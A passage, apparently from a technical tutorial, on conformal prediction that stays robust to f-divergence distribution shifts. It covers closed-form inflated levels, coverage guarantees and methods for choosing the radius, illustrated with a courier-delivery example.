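| 0.9625 to 0.9750 | 0.96875 | 0.0501 | lower |

The search converges to 0.9687. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps shrink it from 0.1 to less than 0.0001.

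### Closed forms

For the chi-square divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)². The two likelihood ratios differ from 1 by (z − β)/β and −(z − β)/(1 − β), so

d(z, β) = ½ [(z − β)²/β + (z − β)²/(1 − β)] = (z − β)² / (2β(1 − β)).

Setting this equal to ρ and taking the smaller solution gives

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)), or 0 if this is negative.

If we record a covered outcome as 1 and a miss as 0, the standard deviation of the result is √(β(1 − β)). The worst shift in the ball therefore lowers coverage by √(2ρ) standard deviations. Solving the same equation for β gives the inflated level:

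g⁻¹(τ) = [τ + ρ + √(ρ² + 2ρτ(1 − τ))] / (1 + 2ρ).

Cauchois and colleagues print the formula for g next to f(t) = (t − 1)², but it is correct only for f(t) = ½(t − 1)². For (t − 1)², the 2ρ under the root should be ρ. A user who measured the shift with (t − 1)² and applied the printed formula would get sets that are safe but wider than necessary. With a target of 0.90 and ρ = 0.05, the level would be 0.961 instead of 0.949.

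For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1|, and the two terms of d(z, β) are both ½|z − β|. Their sum is |z − β|, so

g(β) = β − ρ, or 0 if this is negative, and g⁻¹(τ) = τ + ρ, up to a maximum of 1.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for g. The revised version of the paper by Cauchois and colleagues uses f(t) = |t − 1| instead, so its ρ is twice the total variation distance and its formulas contain ρ/2.

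For KL, f(t) = t log t and

d(z, β) = z log(z/β) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

This equation has no simple solution for either variable, so the user needs the binary search.

The table shows both functions for a target of 0.90. The third column gives the worst-case coverage if the user keeps the ordinary 90% threshold, and the last column gives the level that restores 90% coverage.

| Divergence | Radius ρ | Worst-case coverage g(0.90) | Inflated level g⁻¹(0.90) |
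|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
| Chi-square | 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.961 |
| Chi-square | 0.10 | 0.766 | 0.973 |
| KL | 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.937 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.793 | 0.969 |
| KL | 0.10 | 0.743 | 0.983 |

For KL and chi-square, the worst-case fall in coverage is larger than the increase in level needed to offset it. At a chi-square radius of 0.05, coverage can fall by 9.5 percentage points, but raising the level by 6.1 points is enough to maintain the target coverage. At the higher level, fewer calibration scores lie above the threshold, so the same increase in misses requires a larger likelihood ratio, which uses more of the permitted divergence.

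### Why equal radii differ

At a radius of ρ = 0.01, total variation raises the level by one percentage point and chi-square raises it by three and a half. The worst-case loss of coverage is ρ for total variation but proportional to √ρ for chi-square, and √ρ is much larger than ρ when ρ is small. The chi-square ball of radius ρ contains distributions up to √(ρ/2) away in total variation, which is about 0.07 for ρ = 0.01.

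KL and chi-square give nearly the same level at small radii. If f is smooth and the likelihood ratio r stays close to 1, the divergence is approximately ½ f″(1) · E_P[(r − 1)²], and f″(1) = 1 for both. The levels differ more at larger radii because chi-square penalizes large likelihood ratios more heavily. At ρ = 0.10 and the inflated levels in the table, the worst distribution in the chi-square ball makes misses 3.7 times as common as in calibration, compared with 6 times for the KL ball.

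The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of f. Doubling f doubles every divergence, so the ball of radius 0.05 under f contains the same distributions as the ball of radius 0.10 under 2f. Statisticians adjust for this when they use a ball to express sampling error. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the radius as f″(1)/(2n) times a quantile of the chi-square distribution, where n is the sample size. For an outcome with two categories, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, this is 0.0019 for KL and for chi-square with the factor ½, and 0.0038 for (t − 1)². The formula does not apply to total variation because ½|t − 1| has no second derivative at t = 1.

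A total variation ball also allows Q to give positive probability to previously impossible scores. KL and chi-square balls exclude every such Q, because f(t)/t grows without limit as t does. For total variation, f(t)/t tends to ½, so Q can move probability up to ρ to scores of any size. If ρ is larger than α, more than a fraction α of the test scores can then lie beyond any finite threshold. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), which studies a neighbourhood related to total variation, likewise notes that the worst-case quantile at level 1 − α becomes trivial once ρ reaches α.

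In the table, ρ = 0.10 equals α, so the inflated level is 1. The corresponding quantile is the largest score possible under P, which is generally impossible to determine from a finite sample. The 2020 version of Cauchois and colleagues avoids these cases by requiring f(t)/t to grow without limit, which excludes total variation. Their revision drops this condition and adds the total variation formulas. Another solution is to assume that Q gives no probability to anything impossible under P, as *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* does. The largest score possible under P is then always a safe threshold, but it may be infinite or so large that the sets are useless. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) makes a similar assumption about the adjusted risk in chance constraints.

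### A worked example

Suppose the courier firm has 1,000 calibration deliveries, wants 90% coverage, and chooses a chi-square ball of radius 0.05.

1. Without protection against shift, the rank of the threshold is 1,001 × 0.90 = 900.9, rounded up to 901. The 901st smallest error is 12 minutes, so a delivery with an estimate of 30 minutes gets the interval from 18 to 42.
2. The inflated level is [0.95 + √(0.0025 + 0.009)]/1.1 = 0.9611.
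3. The new rank is 1,001 × 0.9611 = 962.1, rounded up to 963. (Multiplying by 1,001 instead of 1,000 corrects for the finite sample, as in ordinary conformal prediction.)
4. The 963rd smallest error is 15 minutes, so the interval now runs from 15 to 45.

The interval has grown from 24 to 30 minutes. Under the calibration distribution, a threshold at exactly the inflated level has a miss rate of 3.9%. The worst distribution in the ball makes errors above this threshold about 2.6 times as common and all smaller errors about 6% less common, which raises the miss rate to 10%. If the firm had kept the ordinary threshold, the miss rate could have risen to 19.5%.

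How much the interval widens between rank 901 and rank 963 depends on the distribution of the errors. The increase of a quarter here, from 12 to 15 minutes, is roughly what normally distributed signed errors would give. If the absolute errors instead had an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, and the 901st were again 12 minutes, the 963rd would be about 17 minutes and the interval would run from 13 to 47 minutes.

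With the same radius of 0.05, the firm would use the 951st error for total variation and the 970th for KL.

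## When the guarantee holds, and what it costs

The inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α) protects against every shift in the ball if the user knows the distribution P of the calibration scores exactly. In practice the user has only n scores, but Cauchois and colleagues proved that using this sample in place of P reduces coverage very little. Their theorem also gives the coverage when the true shift ρ* is larger than the chosen radius ρ.

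### Coverage with a finite sample

Let β be the inflated level, and let the threshold q̂ be the β quantile of the n calibration scores, which is the k-th smallest score, where k is nβ rounded up. F(q) is the probability that a score drawn from P is at most q. As before, g is the worst-case coverage function for the chosen radius ρ, and g* is the same function with the radius set to the true shift ρ*.

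Proposition 2 of Cauchois and colleagues concerns a single calibration sample. Given that sample,

coverage ≥ g*(F(q̂)).

Given the calibration data, q̂ is a fixed number. If the test score is independent of those data, conditioning on them doesn't change its distribution, which still has divergence ρ* from P. By the definition of g*, the threshold q̂ has coverage of at least g*(F(q̂)) under any such distribution.

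Theorem 1 averages this over calibration samples:

coverage ≥ g*(k/(n + 1)).

Because g* is convex, the average of g*(F(q̂)) is at least g* of the average of F(q̂), by Jensen's inequality. The average of F(q̂) is the probability that a fresh score from P is at most q̂, which is at least k/(n + 1) by the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. Since g* never decreases, the theorem follows. The proof allows ties between scores.

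If ρ* is at most ρ, then g* is at least g, and the bound becomes g(k/(n + 1)). This can be slightly below 1 − α, because k/(n + 1) can be slightly below β. Corollary 2.1 limits the shortfall. A convex function lies above its tangent, so moving from β down to nβ/(n + 1) lowers g by at most its slope at β times β/(n + 1):

coverage ≥ 1 − α − c/(n + 1), where c = β · g′(β).

For a 90% target, c is 0.9 without protection against shift, 1.7 for a chi-square ball of radius 0.05, and 2.7 for a KL ball of radius 0.10. With 1,000 calibration scores, the shortfall is therefore at most 0.3 percentage points in all three cases.

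Corollary 2.2 removes the shortfall. The user replaces α with

αₙ = 1 − g((1 + 1/n)β),

which looks complicated but only raises the quantile level from β to (1 + 1/n)β. The rank is then (n + 1)β rounded up, so k/(n + 1) is at least β and coverage is at least g(β) = 1 − α. The courier firm made this correction when it used the 963rd of its 1,000 errors. Without it, the firm would have used the 962nd, with a guaranteed coverage of 89.98%.

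The corrected guarantee is still an average over calibration samples. If the firm's scores have no ties, F(q̂) for the 963rd error has a mean of 96.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Near that level, g falls by about 1.8 points for every point F(q̂) falls, so the guaranteed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points across samples. Under Proposition 2, the firm can get a 90% guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration samples by using the 972nd error.

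### How many calibration scores a finite set requires

The corrected level (1 + 1/n)β must not exceed 1, since otherwise the rank is above n and the threshold is infinite. A finite set therefore requires

n ≥ β/(1 − β).

| Ball | Smallest n, target 90% | Smallest n, target 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9 | 19 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.05 | 19 | no n is enough |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.05 | 25 | 74 |
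| Chi-square, ρ = 0.10 | 36 | 115 |
| KL, ρ = 0.05 | 31 | 123 |
| KL, ρ = 0.10 | 60 | 372 |

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) likewise points out that the number of calibration examples, the permitted failure rate and the size of the shift restrict one another, so a user with few examples can't freely choose the other two.

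Leaving out the correction makes the threshold finite for any n, but the guaranteed coverage can still be low. With 20 scores and a KL ball of radius 0.10, the uncorrected threshold is the largest score, and Theorem 1 guarantees only 83% coverage.

### Conditions on the data, the score and the radius

The 90% guarantee requires ρ* to be at most ρ. Suppose the courier firm protects itself against a chi-square shift of 0.05, and then half of its deliveries go to the country, which is the shift of 0.89 described earlier. Theorem 1 still applies, but it now guarantees only 70% coverage.

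The calibration scores must be independent draws from P, and the test score must be independent of them. The abstract of the 2020 paper says that exchangeable training data are enough, but Theorem 1 assumes independence, and coverage can fall short without it. Suppose half of all weeks are dry, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, and half are snowy, with errors spread evenly between 10 and 20. The firm calibrates on 1,000 deliveries from one week and uses the threshold in other weeks. The calibration errors are exchangeable, and each has the same overall distribution as a later error, so ρ* is zero. But they all come from the same week, so the firm has in effect sampled only one week's conditions. The 96.1% quantile is about 9.6 minutes if that week was dry, which covers 48% of later deliveries, and about 19.6 minutes if it was snowy, which covers 98%. Average coverage is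 73%, even though the firm has allowed for a shift of 0.05.

The user must also fix the score function before looking at the calibration data. If a model trained on the calibration examples reproduces all their outcomes exactly, every quantile of their scores is zero, so raising the quantile level does not widen the intervals. Trying several score functions and keeping the one that gives the narrowest intervals on the calibration data causes a milder version of this problem.

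The same applies to the radius. Suppose customers will not accept a margin above 15 minutes. The firm therefore picks the largest chi-square radius that keeps the threshold within 15 minutes, and advertises 90% coverage for all shifts up to that radius. If a 15-minute margin covers 96.1% of deliveries under P, the correct radius is 0.05. But with 100 calibration deliveries, about one sample in ten has 99 or more errors within 15 minutes. If there are exactly 99, the firm will advertise a radius of 0.17, and a shift of that size can lower coverage to 85%.

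Ai and Ren therefore require an estimated radius ρ̂ to be independent of the data that the method uses. The user can ensure this by estimating the radius on a separate batch of labelled data. Their Theorem 4 also allows for errors in the covariate weights. It shows that coverage is at least g* of the level that ρ̂ implies, minus a term for those errors. If the weights are exact, this is the large-sample form of Theorem 1 above. A cruder argument works without independence. A larger radius never shrinks the sets, so an estimate can do harm only when it is below ρ*. If this happens with probability at most δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ, however the user obtained the estimate.

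Finally, for KL and chi-square, the test distribution must not give positive probability to scores that are impossible under P. Suppose no calibration error can exceed 20 minutes, and then a bridge closes and 1% of deliveries are an hour late. Both divergences are now infinite, so no ball of finite radius includes the new distribution and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee. But if the other 99% of deliveries are as before, coverage falls by at most one percentage point, which a total variation ball of radius 0.01 would allow for.

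This last condition applies to the scores, not the inputs, so the guarantee can still hold for new kinds of input as long as the score distribution stays in the ball. Suppose the firm starts to serve a new town, which receives 20% of all deliveries. None of its addresses could occur in the calibration data, so the KL and chi-square divergences of the inputs are infinite. Suppose also that 20% of errors there exceed 12 minutes, instead of 10%, but that the distribution of errors within each side of that limit is unchanged. The chi-square divergence of the scores is then only 0.002, so even a small ball includes the new score distribution.

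### Which divergences allow the guarantee

The 2020 paper requires f(t)/t to grow without limit, a condition it calls 1-coercivity. Suppose the threshold is high enough that its coverage β under P is close to 1. A test distribution that puts probability m on the scores above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of t = m/(1 − β) there. These scores contribute (1 − β) f(t) to the divergence, which equals m · f(t)/t. For any fixed m above zero, t goes to infinity as β approaches 1, and if f is 1-coercive, the contribution does too. The largest m that a ball of finite radius allows therefore shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so g(1) = 1.

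For KL, f(t)/t is log t, which grows very slowly, while for chi-square it grows roughly like t/2. This makes a large difference for rare events. If an event has probability one in a million under P, a chi-square ball of radius 0.10 allows it a probability of up to 0.045% at test time. A KL ball of the same radius allows up to 1.2%, and a total variation ball allows up to 10%.

Coercivity is sufficient but not necessary. What the proof requires is some level at which the worst-case coverage reaches the target. Since g is highest at 1, Ai and Ren state the condition as

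g(1) ≥ 1 − α.

The KL and chi-square divergences satisfy the condition g(1) ≥ 1 − α for every radius ρ and every α above zero, because g(1) = 1. For total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, g(1) = 1 − ρ, so the condition becomes ρ ≤ α.

Ai and Ren give a weaker condition for total variation, α ≥ ρ/2, which remains in their May 2025 revision. It would be correct for f(t) = |t − 1|, but they define total variation with the factor ½. With α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.15, their condition holds, but coverage can fall to 85%, below the 90% target, even if the threshold is above every score possible under P.

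Even when ρ is below α, a total variation ball can require a lot of data. The inflated level is 1 − α + ρ, so a finite prediction set requires n ≥ (1 − α + ρ)/(α − ρ) calibration scores. For α = 0.10, the minimum n is 19 when ρ = 0.05 and 99 when ρ = 0.09. At ρ = α, no number of scores is enough, which is why the table above has no value for total variation at a 95% target.

### Choosing too small or too large a radius

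Since ρ* is usually unknown, the user needs to know how much an error in the radius matters. The table below applies Theorem 1 to the chi-square divergence with a target of 90%, ignoring terms that vanish as n grows. The last two columns show how much wider the intervals become, first for normally distributed signed errors and then for exponentially distributed absolute errors, which have a longer tail.

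| Chosen ρ | Coverage if ρ* = 0 | Minimum if ρ* = 0.01 | Minimum if ρ* = 0.05 | Minimum if ρ* = 0.10 | Extra width, normal | Extra width, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 26% | 41% |
| 0.10 | 0.973 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 34% | 57% |

If a user sets the radius to ρ = 0.01 and the distribution doesn't shift, the sets cover 93.5% of outcomes instead of 90%, and for normal errors the intervals are 12% wider than necessary. If the true shift is 0.05, coverage can fall to 85.7%. Without any protection it could fall to 80.5%, so even a radius one fifth of the true shift more than halves the largest possible shortfall, from 9.5 points to 4.3.

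Cauchois and colleagues describe this as a graceful loss of coverage. The worst-case loss grows with the square root of the true shift, so coverage does not collapse suddenly at the edge of the ball, but it can keep falling beyond it. If a user chose ρ = 0.01 and the true shift is 0.5, which is possible if the test data come from only half of the calibration population, the minimum coverage is 69%.

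Intervals widen fastest when the radius is small. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 widens normal intervals by 12%, whereas doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 widens them by only another 7%.

### Why the sets are usually wider than necessary

The sets reach exactly the target coverage, apart from the finite-sample terms, only if the test distribution is the worst one in the ball. For the chi-square divergence there is a simple formula for how close a given shift comes to that. Let r be the likelihood ratio of the test scores. The change in coverage at a threshold t is the average of (r − 1) · 1{S ≤ t} under P, which is the covariance between r and the indicator of being covered. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of r is √(2ρ*), so

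change in coverage = correlation × √(2ρ*) × √(β(1 − β)).

The worst case is a correlation of −1, where the shift makes all misses more common by the same factor and depends on nothing else about the scores. Real shifts rarely look like this. The formula also holds with the likelihood ratio and divergence of the full data. When the courier firm's deliveries moved to the country, coverage fell by 20 points out of a possible 40, so the correlation for the full data was −0.5.

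Suppose the scores shift by 0.05 with a correlation of −0.2. Coverage at the ordinary threshold falls only from 90% to 88.1%. If the correlation is the same at nearby thresholds, a level of 91.7% is enough to restore the target, and normal intervals grow by 5.5% instead of 26%. But the user would have to know the correlation in advance, and it depends on unseen test outcomes.

Some evidence exists on how adversarial natural shifts are, although it concerns estimates of treatment effects, not conformal sets. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analysed 680 replication studies of 25 social science hypotheses, carried out at 65 sites. They used the data from one site to predict the estimate at another. Intervals that assumed no shift, or only a covariate shift, covered the other site's estimate too rarely. Intervals based on the worst conditional shift had valid coverage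 when the data determined the size of that shift, but they were too wide. The observed shifts looked more like the sum of many small random changes than like an adversarial shift.

These laboratories were all trying to follow the same protocol, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to such settings. One of their counterexamples is a site that deliberately recruits a different kind of participant. A more extreme one would be someone trying to defeat a fraud detector, where the worst case may be a reasonable description of the shift.

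A radius chosen for the full data can also be much larger than the shift in the scores. In the earlier example of an input with 100 slightly shifted coordinates, the chi-square divergence of the inputs is about 7,000, but if the score does not depend on those coordinates, no inflation is needed. A user who set ρ to 7,000 would need about 1.4 million calibration scores to get a finite threshold for 90% coverage. Ai and Ren got infinite intervals in their simulations when they added the divergence of the inputs to the radius.

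The remaining source of excess width is overestimating the shift in the scores. If that shift is 0.01 and the user chooses a radius of 0.10, coverage is at least 95.0%, and normal intervals are 34% wider than ordinary conformal intervals, although 12% would have been enough. The effects of the three sources add up. If coverage on new labelled data is well above 90%, the user can't tell from that number alone which source is responsible, but a smaller radius would reduce the excess in each case.

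### Subgroups can still be under-covered

As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs. The courier firm's robust threshold has a miss rate of 3.9% under P. Country deliveries make up 10% of the total, so if every miss is a country delivery, the intervals still miss 39% of country deliveries.

In principle, a large enough ball also guarantees coverage within subgroups, because restricting the data to a subgroup is itself a distribution shift. If the subgroup makes up a fraction p of the population, the likelihood ratio is 1/p inside it and zero outside. The chi-square divergence is then ½(1/p − 1) and the KL divergence is log(1/p). For the country deliveries, with p = 0.1, these are 4.5 and 2.3.

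Radii of this size are impractical. For 90% coverage, the chi-square ball raises the level to 99.89%, so the firm needs at least 918 calibration deliveries for a finite threshold. The KL ball raises the level so close to 1 that the firm would need more than 200 billion. But a level of 99% is enough to keep 90% coverage in any group that makes up 10% of the population, since even if all the misses fall in that group, they affect only a tenth of its members. The balls require higher levels because they also contain distributions that put far more weight on the misses than restricting to a tenth of the population can.

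## Choosing the radius

The coverage guarantee depends on the radius ρ, which the user must choose before seeing any test outcomes. Suppose two courier firms have identical calibration data, but road works begin next week in only one firm's city. Any formula that uses only the calibration data gives both firms the same radius, although the true shift ρ* is zero for one and may be large for the other. Choosing a radius therefore requires an assumption about how future data will differ from the calibration data.

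Some formulas compute a radius from the data alone, but as *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes, they only ensure that, with a chosen probability (for example 95%), the ball around the sample contains the population the sample came from. This protects against sampling error but not against distribution shift, such as a change caused by road works.

### Using the variation between regions

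Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius by assuming that future shifts will resemble the differences already visible between regions of the input space. If a model does worse on some inputs than on others, those inputs may become more common, and there is no reason to expect future data to vary less than present data. They call this approach well motivated but heuristic.

For example, suppose a third of the courier firm's trips are short, a third medium and a third long, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are 4, 6 and 10.5 minutes respectively. A threshold of 12 minutes covers 90% of all trips but only 75% of long ones. A threshold of 17.3 minutes covers 90% of long trips and a larger share of short and medium ones, so it keeps at least 90% coverage for any future mix of the three groups.

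Users usually don't know in advance which regions have low coverage. Cauchois and colleagues search for them among slabs, which are sets of inputs with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b for some direction v. If v points along trip distance, one slab might contain all trips between 5 and 8 kilometres. Each slab must contain at least a share δ of the data, because otherwise the worst slab could be a single delivery whose true value falls outside its prediction set.

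Searching all directions for the slab with the lowest coverage is computationally hard when there are many inputs. Cauchois and colleagues propose sampling directions or fitting a regression instead.

### Algorithm 1: sampling directions

1. Draw k directions at random, for example uniformly.
2. For each direction v, sort the calibration examples by vᵀx. Among all runs of consecutive examples that contain at least a share δ of the data, find the one with the lowest coverage.
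3. Raise the threshold until even this slab has coverage 1 − α, and call the result q_v.
4. Take as the final threshold q̂ the (1 − α_v) quantile of the k values q_v. In at least a share 1 − α_v of the sampled directions, every large enough slab then has coverage of at least 1 − α.
5. Let β̂ be the share of calibration scores up to q̂. The radius is ρ̂ = d(1 − α, β̂), where d is the two-coin divergence used earlier to compute the inflated level.

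In their tests on synthetic data, Cauchois and colleagues used k = 5,000, δ = 1/3 and α_v = 0.05.

If the courier firm searches only along trip distance with δ = 1/3, the worst slab consists of the long trips and the threshold is 17.3 minutes, which covers 96.5% of all calibration trips. For the chi-square divergence, d(0.90, 0.965) gives a radius of about 0.064.

The choice of δ limits how large the radius can be. If the overall miss rate is at most αδ, no slab with a share of δ or more can have a miss rate above α, even if it contains every miss. Apart from rounding, the algorithm therefore never raises the level above 1 − αδ. For 90% coverage and δ = 1/3, the highest possible level is 96.7%, which corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.069. With δ = 0.1, the maximum radius is 0.41. The user in effect chooses δ instead of ρ, and δ is easier to interpret because it is the size of the smallest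 group that needs protection.

Theorem 2 of Cauchois and colleagues shows that the method works in large samples. It involves the VC dimension V, a measure of how flexible a family of sets is, which for slabs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the calibration data and the sampled directions, the result of Algorithm 1 holds for the true distribution with three errors, in which c is a constant:

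- The coverage in the slabs can be lower than 1 − α by c√((V log n + t)/(δn)).
- The slabs must have a share of at least δ + c√((V log n + t)/n).
- The share of directions with this coverage can be lower than 1 − α_v by c√((1 + t)/k).

If the scores have a continuous distribution, the theorem also limits overcoverage. The worst slab's coverage is at most slightly above 1 − α in at least roughly a fraction α_v of directions.

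The theorem gives no usable number for a particular sample because Cauchois and colleagues don't specify c. Even with c = 1 and V = 10, the first error is about 23 percentage points for 5,000 calibration examples and δ = 1/3.

Random directions can also miss the direction along which errors grow. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. With 1,000 dimensions this is 0.03, so almost all sampled directions are nearly perpendicular to the one along which errors grow. Slabs in those directions mix easy and hard inputs in nearly the usual proportions, so the algorithm finds little variation in coverage. On the other hand, the worst of many slabs has low coverage partly by chance, which raises the threshold even if the true coverage is the same everywhere.

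### Every threshold corresponds to a radius

Step 5 of Algorithm 1 doesn't change the prediction set. Lemma 3.1 of Cauchois and colleagues shows that if all calibration scores are distinct, the set with threshold q̂ is identical to the robust set with radius ρ̂. Suppose q̂ is the j-th smallest of the n scores. Every inflated level above (j − 1)/n and up to j/n selects this score. As ρ increases, the inflated level rises continuously, and ρ̂ is the radius at which it reaches j/n. (If q̂ is the largest score, the formula gives an infinite KL or chi-square radius, because no calibration score lies above it. This does not mean that the set withstands every shift.)

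The choice of f therefore affects only how the user describes the further shifts that the set withstands, not which set the algorithm returns. For three divergences, the table shows the radius that corresponds to the courier firm's 17.3-minute threshold and the sizes of two possible shifts. In the first, furniture deliveries grow from 0.1% to 1.4% of the total. In the second, the firm loses a tenth of its deliveries, all from one group of customers.

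| Divergence | Radius ρ̂ | More furniture | Lost customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.056 |
| KL | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| Total variation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

The growth in furniture deliveries is outside the chi-square ball, and the loss of customers is outside the other two balls. The firm's intervals keep 90% coverage under either shift because each shift is inside at least one ball.

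The intervals also keep their coverage under some shifts outside all three balls. If every future trip is long, the chi-square divergence of the inputs is 1 and the KL divergence is 1.1, but coverage is still 90% because the algorithm checked that slab directly. The balls protect against changes that the slabs do not represent, including conditional shifts. Road works could still cause a conditional shift much larger than ρ̂, since differences between short and long trips can't be used to predict the effects of future road works.

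The same scores determine both ρ̂ and the threshold, so Theorem 1 applies only if the user instead estimates ρ̂ on a separate part of the calibration data.

### Algorithm 2: finding one bad direction by regression

Algorithm 2 estimates a single direction along which the scores grow. The user splits the calibration data in two and fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs in the first part. The coefficient vector v̂ is the estimated bad direction. In the second part, the user raises the threshold until the worst slab along v̂ has coverage 1 − α, then converts the threshold into a radius as before. Cauchois and colleagues also tried replacing the regression with a classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

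The regression takes time proportional to nd·min(n, d), while Algorithm 1 takes time proportional to knd. With 10 inputs and 5,000 sampled directions, the regression is roughly 500 times faster.

Cauchois and colleagues motivate the method with the model

Y = μ(X) + h(vᵀX) · ε,

where ε is standard normal noise independent of X and h is a function that never decreases. The noise grows along v, as the courier firm's errors grow with distance. Ordinary conformal intervals have the same width everywhere, so they are too narrow where vᵀX is large, and a shift of the inputs in that direction lowers coverage.

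Theorem 3 gives conditions under which Algorithm 2 protects against shifts in every direction, not only along v̂. It concerns half-spaces, which are slabs with one side open, such as all trips longer than 8 kilometres. The main condition is a strong ordering assumption. There must be one direction v* such that

- the distribution of the scores moves upwards as the half-space moves further along v*, and
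- no half-space in another direction with at least the same share of the data has a higher score distribution.

Under this assumption, v* is the worst direction at every threshold. If the score function and v̂ also converge to their limits, and the scores and inputs have continuous distributions, then the lowest coverage of any half-space with a share of at least δ is at least 1 − α in the limit as n grows. If ties between scores also become rare, the limit is exactly 1 − α. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

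The noise model satisfies the ordering assumption if the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the score is the distance of y from the true mean μ(x). Least squares then finds v*, given enough data. Least squares can fail in simple cases where the ordering does not hold. For example, errors may be large early in the morning and late in the evening but small at midday. If the pattern is symmetric, the regression coefficient for the time of day is zero, so v̂ points in some other direction and the algorithm misses the poor coverage at both ends of the day. Cauchois and colleagues acknowledge that such strong assumptions conflict with the aim of coverage for any distribution, and they leave the right level of robustness as an open question.

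### Why divergences are hard to estimate

A user with some labelled data from the target population can try to estimate ρ* directly. Ai and Ren suggest using a small sample of such data to estimate an upper bound on the radius. However, f-divergences are hard to estimate from samples, and upper bounds on them are especially hard.

Two samples of continuous scores usually have no values in common, so the KL and chi-square divergences between their empirical distributions are infinite and the total variation distance is 1, even if both samples come from the same population. Grouping the scores into bins avoids this but creates other errors. With 1,000 scores in each sample and 100 equally likely bins, random differences between the bin counts produce an average chi-square divergence of about 0.10 when there is no shift. With ten bins the average is 0.009, but by the data-processing inequality,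 coarse bins can hide part of a real shift.

Rare events also make the divergence hard to bound from a sample. Suppose an event has probability one in a million under calibration and one in a thousand at test time. It adds about 0.5 to the chi-square divergence, but a sample of 500 target examples has a 61% chance of not containing it. A user who sees nothing unusual in such a sample therefore can't conclude that the divergence is below 0.5. The event can lower coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points, so much of the difficulty comes from parts of the distribution that hardly affect coverage.

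Conditional shifts are even harder to estimate, because when inputs are continuous, the user sees each input at most once and cannot compare the outcomes at that input in the two populations. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that some target inputs may not occur in the source population, in which case the usual measures of conditional shift can't be rigorously computed on real data. The paper replaces them with measures based on optimal transport, which matches nearby inputs and can be estimated from samples.

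### Using an estimated radius

Ai and Ren's Theorem 4 shows how an error in the estimated radius affects coverage. Since they reweight for the inputs and use the ball only for the conditional shift, ρ* is here the largest divergence between the two distributions of Y given X = x at any input x, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Let b be the inflated level that the estimate ρ̂ gives, let g* be the worst-case coverage function for the radius ρ*, and let ŵ be the estimated weights, scaled to average 1. Then

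coverage ≥ g*(b) − ½ g*′(b) · E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

Suppose the user estimates a chi-square radius of 0.03 but the true value is 0.05. For a 90% target, b is 95.2% and g*(b) is 88.5%. If the weights are also wrong, by a total variation distance of 0.02, the second term lowers the guaranteed coverage by another 3.3 points, to 85.1%, because g* has a slope of about 1.7 at b.

The labelled target sample must be separate from the data that the method uses, because ρ̂ must be independent of that data. A user who has such a sample may not need a radius, though, since nine labelled examples from the target population are enough for ordinary conformal prediction to produce finite sets with 90% coverage. With 50 examples, the standard deviation of coverage between samples is about 4 percentage points. The radius is more useful if the user expects the population to change again after collecting the labels.

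*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies a similar problem with a ball defined by transport distance. It uses target data to correct the fitted distribution, so the radius only has to cover the remaining errors. These errors, and therefore the radius, shrink to zero as the calibration sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow.

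### Past shifts, domain knowledge and a range of radii

A user who has seen many earlier shifts can apply conformal prediction to the radius. Suppose the courier firm has opened in 19 cities and measured the shift in each. If the next city is exchangeable with these, its shift is at most the largest of the 19 with probability at least 95%. The firm can then use that largest shift as the radius and aim for 95% coverage. Overall coverage is still at least 90%, because the chance that the radius is too small is at most 5%.

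*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops this idea for Wasserstein balls. A model predicts the radius for each new problem, and split conformal prediction adds a margin based on the model's errors on past problems. When the past radii are unknown, the user can calibrate on conservative substitutes. The past problems and the new one must be exchangeable, which they would not be if, for example, traffic became less predictable every year. The paper's experiments therefore apply ordinary split conformal prediction only to independently drawn tasks.

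Sometimes domain knowledge gives a radius directly. If the courier firm is sure that the share of country deliveries will rise from 10% to at most 15%, and that nothing else will change, the chi-square divergence is at most 0.014. But a user who knows this much about the inputs could usually reweight the calibration data instead. A radius of 0.014 also does not allow for an additional conditional shift.

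When there is no basis for choosing a single radius, Ai and Ren suggest computing the sets for a range of radii. In their simulations, they used KL radii from 0.005 to 0.025. The courier firm could publish one interval for each radius, and customers could decide how much width to accept in return for protection. But customers couldn't tell from the list which radius is realistic.

### Predicting the conditional shift from the inputs

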